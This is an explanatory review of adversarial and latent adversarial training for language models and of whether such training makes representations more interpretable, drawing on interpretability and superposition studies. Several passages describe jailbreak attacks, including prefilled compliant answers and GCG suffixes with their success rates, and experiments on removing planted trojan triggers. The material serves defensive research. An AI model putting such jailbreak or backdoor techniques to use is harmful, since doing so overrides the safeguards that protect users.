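# Telling concept-like representations apart from merely perturbation-resistant ones in language models

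## Background: how language models are trained against perturbations

Adversarial training makes a neural network more resistant to perturbations. During training, an optimization procedure searches for the small change to the network's input or internal state that most disrupts its behavior, and the network learns to behave correctly despite that change. Researchers developed the method in image recognition, where changes too slight for a person to see can cause a misclassification. They now also apply it to large language models, mostly to stop them from complying with harmful requests when a user disguises the request or pads it with adversarial text (a "jailbreak").

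A language model trained against perturbations resists them, at least the kinds used in training. Some researchers suspect that the training also leads the model to represent its inputs in a form that people can interpret more easily. That is a separate claim, and testing it requires some knowledge of how a language model works internally and what the training does.

### Activations and directions

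A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then computes a probability for every possible next token. Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta model used in several of the studies below, has 32 layers. The vector computed at one layer for one token is called an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads from a running activation vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, the residual stream has 768 entries per token.

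An activation is a point in a high-dimensional space. A direction is a unit vector in that space, and researchers often use one to represent a single concept or behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls the assumption behind this the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode high-level concepts such as gender, tense or honesty as directions or low-dimensional subspaces.

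Several tools rely on this assumption. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a given property from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that reconstructs each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations while it runs.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss L small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the desired output y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second optimization inside the first:

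$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input and δ is a disturbance added to it. The perturbation radius ε limits the length of δ, so the disturbed inputs fill a ball around x. The inner maximum represents the attack and is the highest loss that any permitted disturbance can produce. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the weights to make that loss small.

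Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it. One step goes as follows.

1. Pick a random δ inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and move δ a short way along it, so that the loss rises.
3. If δ has left the ball, project it back to the nearest point inside. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Hold δ fixed and update the weights θ so that the loss at x + δ falls.

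Steps 1 to 3 are called projected gradient descent (PGD), although they ascend the loss. For example, Elimadi (2026) ran ten such steps per update on GPT-2 Small in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. Elimadi also blended the attacked loss with the ordinary one, as (1 − α)L_clean + αL_adv with α at 0.2 or 0.5. Many language-model recipes likewise include some unperturbed training so that the model stays useful.

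The loop gives no proof that it has found the worst disturbance. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This is good evidence for small image classifiers, but an isolated, much worse point that gradients do not lead to could still exist.

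A low worst-case loss also doesn't guarantee robustness to perturbations larger than ε or of a different kind. In the image experiments in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), most checkpoints from most runs that trained against bounded pixel changes were less robust to a set of 18 other attacks than the network was before that training.

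### Embedding-space training

This loop can't be applied directly to text because text is made of discrete tokens. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a hundredth, but there is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Attacks that stay within real text have to search over combinations of tokens, and a standard one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to find a single adversarial suffix. An earlier method, R2D2, trained on GCG attacks anyway, which took a great deal of compute.

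Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the attack to the token embeddings, where gradients are available. (Others had done this with older models such as BERT.) Every token in the prompt receives its own disturbance δᵢ, and each has to stay within ε. The attack is also targeted. For a harmful request x, the attacker looks for the disturbance that makes a specific harmful answer ŷ as probable as possible, and the training step then minimizes

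$$-\log f_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)$$

where f gives the model's probability for an answer. The first term pulls the model toward a safe answer y, which in these experiments was always the same one-line refusal, and the second pushes it away from the harmful one. A further term trains on ordinary conversations, since the makers of R2D2 had found that without it a model may learn to refuse everything. This algorithm is CAT. A variant, CAPO, scores answers relative to the original model's probabilities and does without the extra conversations.

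Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 takes 299 times as much compute as their own training method. Across five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, robustness to perturbed embeddings carried over to attacks made of real text, including GCG. This transfer was not guaranteed, because a perturbed embedding generally corresponds to no token. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, a 2026 theoretical paper, offers an explanation. In its simplified setting, the bound on a model's error under input attacks shrinks as the perturbation radius used in embedding-space training grows.

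### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the disturbance further in, to the hidden layers. Split the network into a first part f, which computes activations from the input, and a second part g, which computes the output from those activations. The objective of Casper and colleagues is then

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

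This objective differs from the standard one only in where δ enters. The attack is untargeted, meaning that it maximizes the ordinary training loss on a good answer rather than pushing the model toward a particular bad answer. Casper and colleagues credit earlier posts about the idea by Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn, and vision researchers had used hidden-layer attacks since at least 2018.

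Casper and colleagues disturbed hidden layers, which users cannot reach, to protect against failures that developers have not thought of. The space of possible inputs is too large to search for whatever triggers such a failure. They argue that hidden activations hold the concepts a network uses in a more compressed and abstract form, so an attack there may set off the harmful computation without anyone having to find the triggering text. The attack is also broader than any input attack, because some activations within the ball correspond to no real input. To avoid meaningless activations, they clipped the disturbed ones to the range of the undisturbed ones in the same batch.

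The latent adversarial training (LAT) experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat perturbed the residual stream at layer 4 of 32. The layer was chosen by trying several and keeping the one that worked best, though an early layer is a slightly odd fit for an argument about abstraction. The experiments tested whether further training on good text would make the model forget bad text and trojans, which are trigger words planted beforehand to set off nonsense output. The controls were copies of the model trained with either attacks on the embeddings or random perturbations of the same length. LAT matched or beat embedding-space training at forgetting bad text. For removing trojans, LAT did better on one dataset and embedding-space training did better on the other, and some settings of every method entrenched the trojans further.

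Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the hidden-layer attack targeted. They searched for the disturbance that makes a chosen harmful completion likely and, in the jailbreak experiments, also makes the harmless one unlikely. With the disturbance in place, they then trained the model toward the harmless completion and away from the harmful one. They attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together to defend against jailbreaks, and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 together to remove backdoors (also called trojans), with a separate limit on the disturbance's length at each layer. They disturbed only the prompt's tokens, because the attack and the training target different completions. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published both this paper and the one on untargeted LAT in 2025.

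In one attack on Llama-3-8B, the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. This succeeded 49% of the time against the original model, 14% after plain refusal training, and 7% after refusal training with attacks on both embeddings and hidden layers. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.638 to 0.613. Training against an untargeted attacker protected similarly well against some jailbreaks but much less well against this one and GCG. The Llama-3 comparison had no version trained with embedding attacks alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from attacking the hidden layers.

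Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the circuitry behind bad behavior, which ordinary fine-tuning only suppresses. They write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this, and they left the analysis of mechanisms to others. In one experiment, they trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them on just two examples, repeated up to 20 times. This closed on average 75% of the gap to the original model for methods without LAT and 60% for methods with it. The knowledge returned so quickly that much of it was probably still in the models, even those trained with LAT.

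### Later uses

Much of the work since then has applied these methods to new tasks or made them more efficient. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses LAT to keep models from leaking private information. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies it to statements about personality, with an attacker that pushes the model to agree with undesirable ones. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) implements it alongside a defense built on SAEs, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes it more efficient, in part by computing the attack on a smaller copy of the network. Among the embedding-based methods, MixAT supplements continuous attacks with some real-text ones, and WARDEN, from *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training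 of Large Language Models* (2026), gives harder adversarial examples more weight.

The settings vary a good deal.

| Work | Where the disturbance enters | Attack steps | Radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | token embeddings | 10 | 0.05 to 0.1 of the average embedding length |
| Elimadi | token embeddings | 10 | 0.05 to 0.1 of the average embedding length |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 | 16 | 6.0 |
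| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | four layers, at about 20, 45, 70 and 90% of depth | 8 | 2.0 |

Activations differ in scale between models and between layers, so a radius of 6.0 in one model is not necessarily three times as demanding as a radius of 2.0 in another. Casper and colleagues found it hard to interpret the size of a hidden-layer perturbation or to choose one on principle.

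### Where the question came from

The idea that robust training might make representations easier for people to interpret comes from image models. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary image classifiers with adversarially trained, or robust, ones by their activations just before the final decision. They altered one photograph's pixels until its activations matched those of a second, unrelated photograph. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the first photograph, so two images with nothing visibly in common had nearly the same representation. With a robust network, the result resembled the second photograph. They also altered images to increase one entry of the activation vector at a time, which produced recognizable patterns such as stripes in robust networks and noise or abstract texture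 in ordinary ones. They suggested that because people ignore tiny pixel changes, a network trained not to respond to them will tend to use the features people use.

Most of this evidence consists of pictures for the reader to judge. The main quantitative result is a plot of how closely the altered photograph's activations can match the target's when the size of the pixel change is limited. For the robust network, the match stayed poor until the limit was far above the training radius. This is partly what robustness means, since small changes to the input can no longer move the activations far, but the effect extends well past the radius at which training enforced it.

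Later studies compared networks with human perception. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues adjusted noise until a network's activations matched those for a natural image, then asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. Certain changes to training or architecture made the images easier to recognize, but in every model, those matched at late layers remained much less recognizable than natural images. A model's vulnerability to adversarial attack also did not reliably predict how recognizable its images were. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) likewise reports that even highly robust networks remain far from human perception, with signs of agreement only in the most robust networks and for some classes.

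Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6 to 51.3%). Much of this follows from the design, because every human answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers, so their average agreement must be near 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

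## What "concept-like" and "perturbation-resistant" mean, and how they come apart

A network can give the same labels as people do through steps that nobody can follow, and a model whose internal steps are easy to name may still fail on unusual inputs. To decide which description fits an adversarially trained language model, we need to define each property so that an experiment could show the model lacks it.

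### Definitions

Perturbation resistance is the easier one to define. As in latent adversarial training, split the network into a part f that computes activations at some layer and a part g that turns them into an answer. Let B sort answers into kinds, such as refusals and compliant answers. The representation of an input x is perturbation-resistant at radius ε if

$$B\big(g(f(x)+\delta)\big)=B\big(g(f(x))\big)\quad\text{for every } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

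The model's score is the share of inputs that satisfy this condition. The score means little without the layer, the choice of tokens to disturb, the measure of length, the radius and the behavior being tested. In practice it is an upper bound, because a single disturbance that changes the behavior is enough to rule an input out, and the search may miss it. An input can satisfy the condition even when the model's behavior is incorrect, since the condition requires only that the behavior stay the same.

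The parts of a concept-like representation, usually directions or features, must match distinctions that people can name, and the model must use those parts as the names suggest. For example, a direction labeled "French text" should be strong on French passages that nobody looked at when choosing the label, and strengthening it should make the model behave as if the text were French.

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, give a formal definition. They treat a person and a model as two systems that each produce a series of intermediate results. The model is interpretable on an input, within a tolerance τ, if some human way of handling that input has results a₁, …, a_N that match the model's results b₁, …, b_N at every step:

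$$\mathrm{dist}(a_i,\,b_i)<\tau\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,N$$

Every step the model takes must also be one the person takes, though the person may take extra steps. Pan and Zhang concede that nobody can check this directly, because a person may recognize a handwritten 4 from its strokes or at a glance, and there is no list of all the ways of doing it. So in practice they show a user how one unit of the network (a single entry of an activation) responds to sample images, and ask whether the unit matches a meaningful concept.

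That is a lenient test, because people readily find patterns and nobody checks the answer. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) instead show participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then ask them to predict which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time. This method tests only the naming condition, though. To learn whether the model uses a feature as its name suggests, experimenters have to change the feature and observe the output.

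Simplicity is a third property, distinct from concept-likeness but easily confused with it. A representation is simple if it has few dimensions or few active features, which can be counted without knowing what they mean. For example, multiplying the 768 entries of a GPT-2 Small activation by a fixed list of random weights and adding up the results gives one number per token. This is about as simple as a representation can be, but it means nothing to a person. A doctor can read a checklist of 200 named symptoms even though it isn't simple. Elimadi compared GPT-2 models trained with and without attacks, measuring how well an SAE reconstructs the activations, how many SAE features are active on a task, and how large a circuit (a subset of the network's connections that reproduces a behavior) the task needs. These measurements relate to how much there is to inspect, but none involves a person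 trying to name a feature.

### Four combinations

A representation can be perturbation-resistant, legible, both, or neither. For example, a sentiment classifier that counts the positive words in a review and subtracts the negative ones is legible but not resistant. Anyone can understand its single internal number, but an attacker can change the classification of any review that scores close to zero by swapping one listed word for an unlisted synonym.

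Trained models can have a similar weakness. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested models that first select part of the input as a rationale and then predict from that part alone. In principle, such a model can leave out text added by an attacker. The models showed some promise at this, but they struggled when the selection step was sensitive to the position or wording of the added text. Training on human-marked rationales did not always help. A reader can see which words the prediction is based on, but the network that selects them may be as opaque as any other.

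A model that refuses every request is resistant but need not be readable. Its final part g ignores the activations, so the condition for resistance holds at any radius, whatever f computes, even if the early layers have random weights. Such a model would get a perfect score on a jailbreak test, which is one reason to also check that a model answers harmless requests.

Usefulness doesn't rule out this combination either. Take any working model, however unreadable, multiply its activations at one layer by 100, and have the next layer divide them by 100 before doing anything else. In symbols, f′ = 100f and g′(h) = g(h/100), so that

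$$g'\big(f'(x)+\delta\big)=g\big(f(x)+\delta/100\big)$$

The new model gives the same answers as the old one to every prompt and withstands perturbations 100 times as large, but its representations are no easier to interpret.

Pan and Zhang offer a possible example of a model with both properties. They trained image classifiers one layer at a time and kept only the units that a user had approved as meaningful. They report that the resulting classifiers withstood adversarial attacks better. However, their evidence that people can understand the classifiers is the user's approval, and they did not test whether people could predict what the classifiers would do.

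An ordinary text classifier can be neither concept-like nor perturbation-resistant. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, give an example with BERT, a 2018 Google language model that researchers often fine-tuned for classification. They changed some names and the year in a favorable film review, so that "George Sanders" became "Halo Sanders" and 1940 became 988. The prediction went from positive, with 100% confidence, to negative, with 80%, although the review still called the film very enjoyable. The prediction was easy to disturb, and whatever the model computed was not quite sentiment as people understand it, because changing names and a year doesn't make a favorable review negative.

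### The argument from robustness to legibility

If resistance doesn't imply legibility in general, the link would have to come from something particular to adversarial training. The usual argument for such a link underlies Engstrom and colleagues' work on images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) had already said that a network with a low loss under every allowed disturbance will have learned representations that are invariant to those disturbances. A review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), states the assumption that people share this invariance: "We suppose humans are invariant to these small perturbations, too." The full argument has four premises.

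1. The disturbances allowed in training are ones that people ignore.
2. Features that do not survive those disturbances are therefore ones that people do not use.
3. Adversarial training removes such features from the network.
4. What remains is closer to human concepts.

The second premise doesn't quite follow from the first, because people can use a feature and still manage without it. Readers use letters to recognize words, for example, but they can usually recognize a word with a typo from its other letters. A network trained to ignore every change that doesn't affect people's final judgment might therefore lose some features that people rely on.

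Whether training removes fragile features is an empirical question. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) found that the features dropped in small artificial networks were exactly the non-robust ones, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training can also increase the number of features in image networks with more capacity. Training might also remove a feature's influence without removing the feature itself. The training objective only requires that the output stay correct, so g could stop using a feature that f still computes, and a probe could still find that feature in the activations.

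Removing fragile features brings a network closer to human concepts only if few of the removed features are human ones and the robust features that remain are not mostly foreign to those concepts. Suppose a model decides that a request is harmful partly because it is long. Length isn't what people mean by harm, but it survives any small disturbance to the prompt's embeddings, so adversarial training does not specifically discourage the model from using it. Comparisons of robust image networks with human perception still found large differences, which suggests that many such features can remain.

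### The missing yardstick

In images, the first premise is easy to check. Researchers choose ε so that the change is small or imperceptible, and anyone can compare the two pictures. The premise is harder to check for text, even when the attacker uses real words. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants assessed more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by nine published attacks. The alterations changed how people understood the texts, although these attacks are supposed to preserve meaning.

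Training a model on a text whose meaning has changed but whose label has not is worse than training it on an unrealistic text, because it pushes the model to ignore a difference that people notice. Some attacks, for example, replace a word with one that a language model predicts is likely in that position, which can turn "the film was good" into "the film was bad". *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) suggests that changes of meaning explain why training against such replacements hurt accuracy, while training against close synonyms mostly did not.

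The check isn't available for activations, because nobody perceives them and so there is no size below which people fail to notice a change. Researchers set the radius in other ways. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, picked the value that gave the best score on held-out data. Elimadi's GPT-2 experiments used a fraction of the average embedding length, as Xhonneux and colleagues did. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, list as a limitation of their study that nobody knows what change in the text a disturbance to the embeddings corresponds to. These ways of setting the radius may all be sensible for making a model robust, but they provide no information about what people ignore.

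Expressing the radius as a fraction of the average length corrects for multiplying all activations by 100, but it does not make the radius meaningful. Suppose we add the same long vector to every activation and have the next layer subtract it. The model would behave as before, but the average length would be greater, so a radius of 10% would cover a larger region.

Casper and colleagues argue that hidden activations are more abstract than the input. If they are right, a short move at a hidden layer might be a small change in meaning, and people might treat small changes in meaning as negligible. The training might then match human perception, although their own purpose didn't require it to.

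This would work only if the distance between activations tracked how much people think the meanings differ. Two prompts whose activations lie within ε of each other would have to call for the same response, since otherwise training would require the model to give one prompt's answer at the point that represents the other. A step of length ε would also have to change the meaning about equally in every direction. And since many points in the ball correspond to no text, people would need some way to judge what those points mean. Researchers could test part of this by asking people how much pairs of prompts differ in meaning and measuring the distance between each pair's activations at each layer. That might also yield the principled radius that Casper and colleagues found hard to choose.

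Abstraction could also count against the argument, because a small disturbance in a more abstract layer is more likely to change a feature that people care about rather than a detail they ignore. For example, a layer might represent the harmfulness of a request compactly, perhaps along the refusal direction (the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests). A small disturbance could then erase the information that a request is harmful. Targeted latent training looks for disturbances that make a harmful answer likely, and some of them may work this way. Training the model to refuse regardless may well make it safer, but the model is then keeping its behavior fixed while a feature that people care about changes.

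### Explanations of adversarially trained text classifiers

In 2021 and 2022, several groups tested whether adversarial training improved the explanations extracted from text classifiers. They mostly used BERT, related models and older recurrent networks, and the explanations were mainly lists of words ranked by importance. These studies are now dated, and their results depend heavily on how each group defined a good explanation.

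*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* measured faithfulness, that is, whether the words in an explanation really matter to the model. The explanations came from LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. The score is the average fall in the model's confidence as the ten top-ranked words disappear one after another:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{D_0+D_1+\dots+D_{10}}{11}$$

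Here Dₖ is the average drop in confidence in the target label when each text loses its k top-ranked words, so D₀ is zero. For BERT, training against synonym swaps raised the score from 7.78 to 10.74 on IMDB film reviews, but only from 33.43 to 34.25 on a set of shorter reviews and from 12.78 to 13.18 on Yelp. Training against replacements proposed by a language model lowered the score on the shorter reviews and Yelp. The score itself may be unreliable, since adding machine-translated copies of the training texts took it from 33.43 to 0.39 on the shorter reviews while accuracy hardly moved. Even if the score is reliable, a faithful explanation may consist of actors' names, if the model uses those.

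Kitada and Iyatomi tested whether two kinds of explanation agree by correlating the weights that a recurrent network's attention mechanism gives to words with a gradient-based measure of word importance. On movie-review sentences, adversarial training on the attention scores raised the correlation from 0.652 to 0.852, and a variant reached 0.876. Adversarial training on the word embeddings, which is closer to what researchers now do with language models, left it at 0.647. Across all ten datasets, the embedding method raised the correlation on eight and lowered it on two, though some changes were very small. Agreement between two automatic rankings makes each more believable as an account of the model, but it is weak evidence that a person would find either sensible.

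In *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, Chen and Ji (2022) argue that a model that gives the same answer to a text and to its altered copy should do so for the same reasons. To measure this consistency, they ranked the words of each text by importance and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Their results cover four models, four datasets and two attacks, which allows 32 comparisons between ordinary and adversarial training. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack rose in all 32, but consistency rose in 14, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 6. In the most striking case, BERT on news articles, accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 31% while tau fell from 0.39 to 0.25.

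This is direct evidence that behavior can become harder to change while the apparent reasons for it become less stable. Chen and Ji's method, FLAT, raised both measures over the ordinary model in every comparison, but its training objective includes a term that pushes a word and its substitute toward equal importance. Consistency also doesn't guarantee legibility, because a model that always relied on the word "cinema" to judge a film would be perfectly consistent, even though its reason would make little sense to a person.

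Li and colleagues used a test closer to human judgment, comparing their model's rationales with passages that people had marked. The model predicts a label and extracts a rationale. Its adversarial training used perturbed embeddings and copies of the texts with names, places and numbers changed. On film reviews, the overlap with human rationales (token F1, where 100 is a perfect match) was 50.6 with adversarial training and 47.7 without it. On a reading-comprehension dataset, it was 57.3 with the training and 54.7 without.

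The improvement is real but has a less interesting explanation. The extractor learned from human rationales, so a better match may only mean that it learned the annotators' habits better. On the film reviews, the altered copies also added 1,198 annotated examples to the original 1,200. The extra data can't explain the whole improvement, because removing only the embedding disturbances also lowered the overlap, to 48.1. But those disturbances may help simply by reducing overfitting. Li and colleagues asked two people to judge a sample of 50 rationales, but this check compared versions of the model with and without a different component, so it does not bear on adversarial training.

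Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, with and without embedding-space adversarial training, and found the neurons most associated with each label. Then they checked how many of the words that most activated those neurons belonged to that part of speech. With adversarial training, the share rose from 13% to 60% for adjectives but fell from 100% to 0% for past-tense verbs. Pooled across the eight labels they report, it rose from 46% (33 of 71 words) to 66% (48 of 73). Parts of speech are distinctions that people can name, so this is some evidence of more concept-like units, though the counts are small (the past-tense figure comes from five words per model) and the gain was uneven.

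The training method that made neurons more specific on one task gave almost no protection against real-text attacks on another, sentiment classification. Attacks that replace words succeeded on average 60.5% of the time on one dataset, compared with 62.0% for ordinary BERT, and 66.2% of the time on the other, compared with 63.8%. If neuron specificity and robustness had a common cause, one would expect them to appear together more reliably.

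### Tests with human judges

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues noted that the claims about robust image networks rested mostly on visualizations and called for experiments with people. Later experiments have made those visualizations look less persuasive. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) found that an adversarially trained network's advantage depends on how researchers generate the images they compare. One such network, a ResNet-18, appeared much closer to human perception than an InceptionV3 when the images were generated without an added constraint. The difference shrank considerably when researchers added a constraint that favors images people find natural.

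Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment is the most informative because participants had to predict what a unit would do. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine image networks, including an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. Some participants saw real photographs that activate a unit, while others saw synthetic images made by adjusting pixels to activate it as strongly as possible. With synthetic images, people predicted the adversarially trained network's units substantially better than the ordinary network's. With photographs, they predicted the two networks' units about equally well, and for both networks they did better than with synthetic images.

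Adversarial training seems to have improved the synthetic images more than the units themselves. Adjusting the pixels of an ordinary network's input tends to produce adversarial patterns. Doing the same with a robust network produces fewer of them, so the images are clearer. This may also explain some of the recognizable patterns Engstrom and colleagues obtained from robust networks.

There seems to be no comparable experiment on adversarially trained language models, but the design would carry over fairly easily. Participants would read passages that activate a feature strongly and passages that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new passages activates it more. The experiment would compare models trained with and without attacks. The passages should be real text, for the same reason that the photographs mattered.

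## Superposition as a possible common cause of fragility and illegibility

A single property of ordinary networks might make them both fragile and hard to read, which would explain how adversarial training could make them more robust and easier to read. The main candidate is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage et al. (2022), who built the standard small-scale models of superposition, suggested that it could help explain adversarial attacks. Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that it may be the primary cause. On their account, features that share dimensions interfere with one another. Attackers can exploit this interference, which also makes it less clear what each unit of the network represents. Adversarial training would help with both problems by reducing the sharing.

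### How packed features interfere

Suppose an activation h is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Write vᵢ for the direction of feature i, a unit vector, and aᵢ for its strength. To read feature j, a later layer projects h onto vⱼ. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

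$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the correct value and the sum is interference. The interference is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a space with n dimensions has room for only n such directions. Llama 3 8B, for example, scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens from a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for those tokens can't all be at right angles.

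Networks can tolerate this overlap because most features are absent from most inputs. A few small overlaps produce a small false reading, which the network can remove by subtracting a constant and setting negative results to zero.

For example, a model might store 100 features in 20 dimensions. If their directions are spread as evenly as possible, a typical pair overlaps by about 0.2, positively or negatively. For simplicity, suppose every overlap is exactly 0.2 in size. If feature 1 is absent from the input and two other features are present at strength 1, the false reading of feature 1 is at most 0.4, and subtracting 0.4 removes it.

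Now an attacker starts from an input with no features present and changes the 99 features other than feature 1 by 0.05 each, raising those that overlap positively with feature 1 and lowering those that overlap negatively. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the reading of feature 1, for a total of 0.99. After the network subtracts 0.4, the reading is still 0.59, even though the attacker did not change feature 1 itself. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the contributions would cancel, leaving a false reading of around 0.1, which the subtraction would remove. This is why a network can tolerate noise but still fail under an attack of the same size.

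The attacker's disturbance has length √99 × 0.05, or about 0.5. Spent entirely on feature 1, it would have raised the reading by 0.5, so the overlaps roughly doubled its effect. For k evenly spread features in n dimensions, the best attack of length ε can change a reading by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{k/n}$$

before the subtraction. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is 2.2 times as much as without any overlap.

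The same packing makes individual units harder to interpret. Each of the 100 directions has length 1, so their squared weights add up to 100. Spread over 20 units, that is an average of 5 per unit, the equivalent of five whole features. The inputs that activate one unit would probably include several unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. With only 20 features, each could have its own unit, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* points out that units also mix features when the feature directions don't line up with the units, even if there is plenty of room.

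The attacker's advantage depends on where the disturbance enters. In the example, the attacker changes the features before the network packs them into 20 dimensions, whereas latent adversarial training adds the disturbance to the packed activation. A vector's projection onto a unit direction can't be longer than the vector, so a disturbance of length 0.5 changes any one reading at that layer by at most 0.5, however many features overlap. Overlap does cause the disturbance to produce false readings of more features at once, and later layers may amplify them. Superposition is therefore a more direct explanation of attacks on pixels or token embeddings than of attacks on the hidden layer where the packing occurs.

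### Toy models

Gorton and Lewis tested the hypothesis on networks small enough for superposition to be measurable. Each network receives 100 numbers x, which are the features, compresses them into 20 hidden units h and tries to reconstruct them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The column's length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The sum of all the squared weights divided by 20 therefore gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition.

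Gorton and Lewis controlled the number of features per dimension indirectly, by varying how often each feature was present. When features are rare, their overlaps seldom matter, so networks learn to represent more of them. The researchers trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time, then attacked them with disturbances 10% as long as the average input. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. This arrangement is relatively harmless because one member of a pair pushes the other's reading below zero, and ReLU sets negative readings to zero.

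Making features rarer also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the networks with more superposition look less vulnerable, since fewer of their outputs respond to small changes. In the reverse experiment, they held the data fixed and trained a second set of networks with half the loss coming from attacked inputs. At the same feature rarity, these networks had fewer features per dimension than the first set and were harder to attack. Having fewer features per dimension often explained only part of the difference in vulnerability, so the arrangement of the overlaps must also matter.

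Stevinson and colleagues more cleanly isolated the effect of packing. Their network receives several numbers for each of k classes, compresses them all into m dimensions, and must then pick the class with the largest total. They could recompute the right answer after an attack, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right answer. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they fixed the number of dimensions and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily.

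They could also predict what the attacks would look like. To make the network prefer class t to class s, the best disturbance δ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_t and w_s are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The disturbances that projected gradient descent found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, while random ones scored about 0. The overlaps also determined whether an attack on one network worked on another. When the training data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the arrangements were free to differ.

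These results show that superposition is sufficient to make a network fragile. Stevinson and colleagues stress that the results do not show it is necessary, and simple cases suggest it isn't. The word-counting sentiment classifier keeps only one number, so nothing can overlap, but it is still fragile. Rescaling a network's activations can also make it more resistant without changing superposition, because the angles between features stay the same.

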